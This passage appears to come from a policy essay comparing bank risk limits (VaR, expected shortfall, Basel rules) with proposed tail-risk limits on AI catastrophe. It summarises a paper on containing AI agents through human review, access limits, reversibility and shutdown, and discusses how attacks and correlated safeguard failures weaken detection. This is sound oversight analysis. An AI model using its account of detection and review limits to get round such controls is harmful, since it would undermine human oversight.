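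Wilkes (2026) reported in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* that market-risk experts thought the American rules gave banks more reason to use models than the British rules did. But expected shortfall may never determine how much capital many banks hold. Banking is therefore a precedent both for preferring expected shortfall to VaR where a firm's own model is good enough and for using the regulator's formula where it isn't.

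### From bank losses to extinction

To argue from this history that AI limits should also use CVaR, an advocate has to assume roughly the following:

1. VaR failed in banking because it ignored the size of extreme losses.
2. A better risk figure leads to less harm when things go wrong.
3. Firms have enough data to estimate the figure.
4. Supervisors can correct the rule after it fails.

VaR's neglect of extreme losses was one cause of the failure, but not clearly the main one. Models that used data from calm years, overstated the benefits of diversification and assumed that assets could be sold quickly would have understated expected shortfall too. As the table shows, switching from VaR to expected shortfall matters more for extinction than for most trading losses, but the reason is mathematical and does not depend on what happened to banks.

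A better risk figure helps a bank because it determines how much capital the bank holds to absorb losses. If a bank with $570 million of capital loses $400 million, its shareholders lose money but its depositors don't. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why nothing similar absorbs the harm caused by AI agents (AI systems that take actions such as making payments or running code).

- Harms have no common unit. There is no agreed exchange rate between a leaked medical record and a dollar.
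- Safeguards aren't interchangeable as dollars are. Spare capacity for human review can't undo an action, and a unit of any safeguard removes an uncertain amount of harm.
- Some harm is irreversible, so a reserve can't make it good afterwards.

They propose replacing capital with containment, which includes human review, limits on what an agent may access and how much it can affect, the ability to reverse its actions, and a way to shut it down. Their risk measure produces a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards instead of a single number. For an agent that makes payments, the set might contain both "a person approves every payment above $10,000" and "no more than $50,000 a day, with a 24-hour delay".

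Their formula for severity shows why extinction is a special case:

$$\text{severity}=\text{magnitude}\times(1-\psi),\qquad \psi=P(\text{detected in time})\times P(\text{put right, once detected}).$$

If a firm detects 90% of wrongful payments in time and recovers 90% of those, ψ is 0.81, and the average severity falls to 19% of the original magnitude. Extinction is irreversible, so the probability of correcting it after detection is zero, and better detection does not reduce its severity.

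Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no amount of spending on detection and reversal can satisfy a tail limit on irreversible harm. Only prevention can, for example by removing the agent's access to the dangerous action. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review can't intercept an irreversible action, but a reviewer who holds up an order for dangerous DNA before the supplier ships it has prevented the harm. Even so, safeguards against extinction have to work before the decisive step. The paper's worked case is financial, with illustrative numbers, and listing a payments agent's dangerous actions is much easier than listing every route to extinction.

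A developer could still hold enough capital or insurance to cover a smaller AI disaster, such as one that causes $1 billion of property damage, and the cost would give it a reason to be careful. But a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, come to $10 trillion, which is more than any company could pay.

A limit without capital behind it also leaves less room for error. If a bank's model understates its risk by half, a multiplier of 2 can correct the estimate, and a bank that is short of capital can sell positions or raise money from investors. A regulator could likewise double an AI developer's CVaR before comparing it with the limit, but that would do little when the concerned and sceptical forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 167.

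AI catastrophes also have no record comparable to banks' daily prices. The Committee's test applies to prices rather than whole disasters, so it doesn't transfer exactly, but a supervisor who wouldn't accept a model of a bond with 20 prices a year would be unlikely to accept a model of extinction. If the rest of the Basel rule also applied, a developer would have to present a severe scenario or else assume the maximum possible loss of 8 billion deaths, which would exceed any lower limit. Banking practice, taken literally, is therefore a reason not to rely on a developer's own CVaR for extinction.

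Finally, the Committee could learn from the crisis because it survived it. It identified what had gone wrong, patched the rules within a year or two and then spent a decade rewriting them. Regulators could do the same after a pandemic or cyberattack, though perhaps too slowly if AI were still advancing fast, but nobody would be left to revise the rules after human extinction.

### What regulators of AI could borrow

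Calibration to a stress period transfers well to AI, even though AI has no equivalent of 2008. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attack can simultaneously make harmful actions more likely, detection less likely and the damage larger. Suppose an agent is under attack 10% of the time. During an attack, it has a 10% chance of taking a harmful action that does $100 million of damage. At other times, the chance is 0.1% and the damage is $1 million. The expected damage is about $1 million, but multiplying the average chance (1.09%) by the average damage ($10.9 million) gives only $119,000, less than an eighth of that. Developers should therefore estimate the parts of a risk model together, under bad conditions such as a determined attacker or a stolen model.

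The halfway treatment of diversification is also useful, particularly for claims that safeguards fail independently. In the earlier example, where four safeguards each fail 10% of the time, it would average the 1 in 10,000 chance that all four fail if they are independent with the 10% chance if they always fail together. The result is about 5%, only half the failure rate of a single safeguard. The weight of one half is arbitrary, but a regulator could ask a developer who wanted more credit for evidence of independence.

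The most valuable lesson may be to distrust firms' own risk models. A bank wants a low risk estimate because capital is expensive, and an AI developer wants one because a high estimate could stop a release. Bank supervisors therefore approve models one trading desk at a time and move desks whose models fail onto the standard formula. An AI regulator could similarly accept a developer's model for ordinary cyberattacks but reject its model for loss of control. The developer would instead report what its system can do and who can use it, and the regulator would supply the estimates of probability and damage. This would stop developers from choosing convenient probabilities, although they could still understate what their systems can do.

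The 2.5% tail fraction doesn't transfer to limits on AI catastrophe, because its match with the old VaR is irrelevant to how much weight a small chance of extinction should get.

Banking also shows how competition can weaken a shared standard. The Commission justified its changes by pointing to delays elsewhere, and its commissioner for financial services said that Europe's banks "must be able to compete on equal terms with their international peers", as The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* reports. The PRA delayed its rules to see what other countries would do, and banks that already follow the new rules hope their regulators will copy the softer American version. Governments that want to attract AI companies would face similar pressure to relax a limit on catastrophe. When banks fail in a country with lax rules, that country bears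 much of the cost, although the 2008 crisis spread widely. But an extinction caused by one country's lax limit on AI would also kill everyone in countries with stricter limits.
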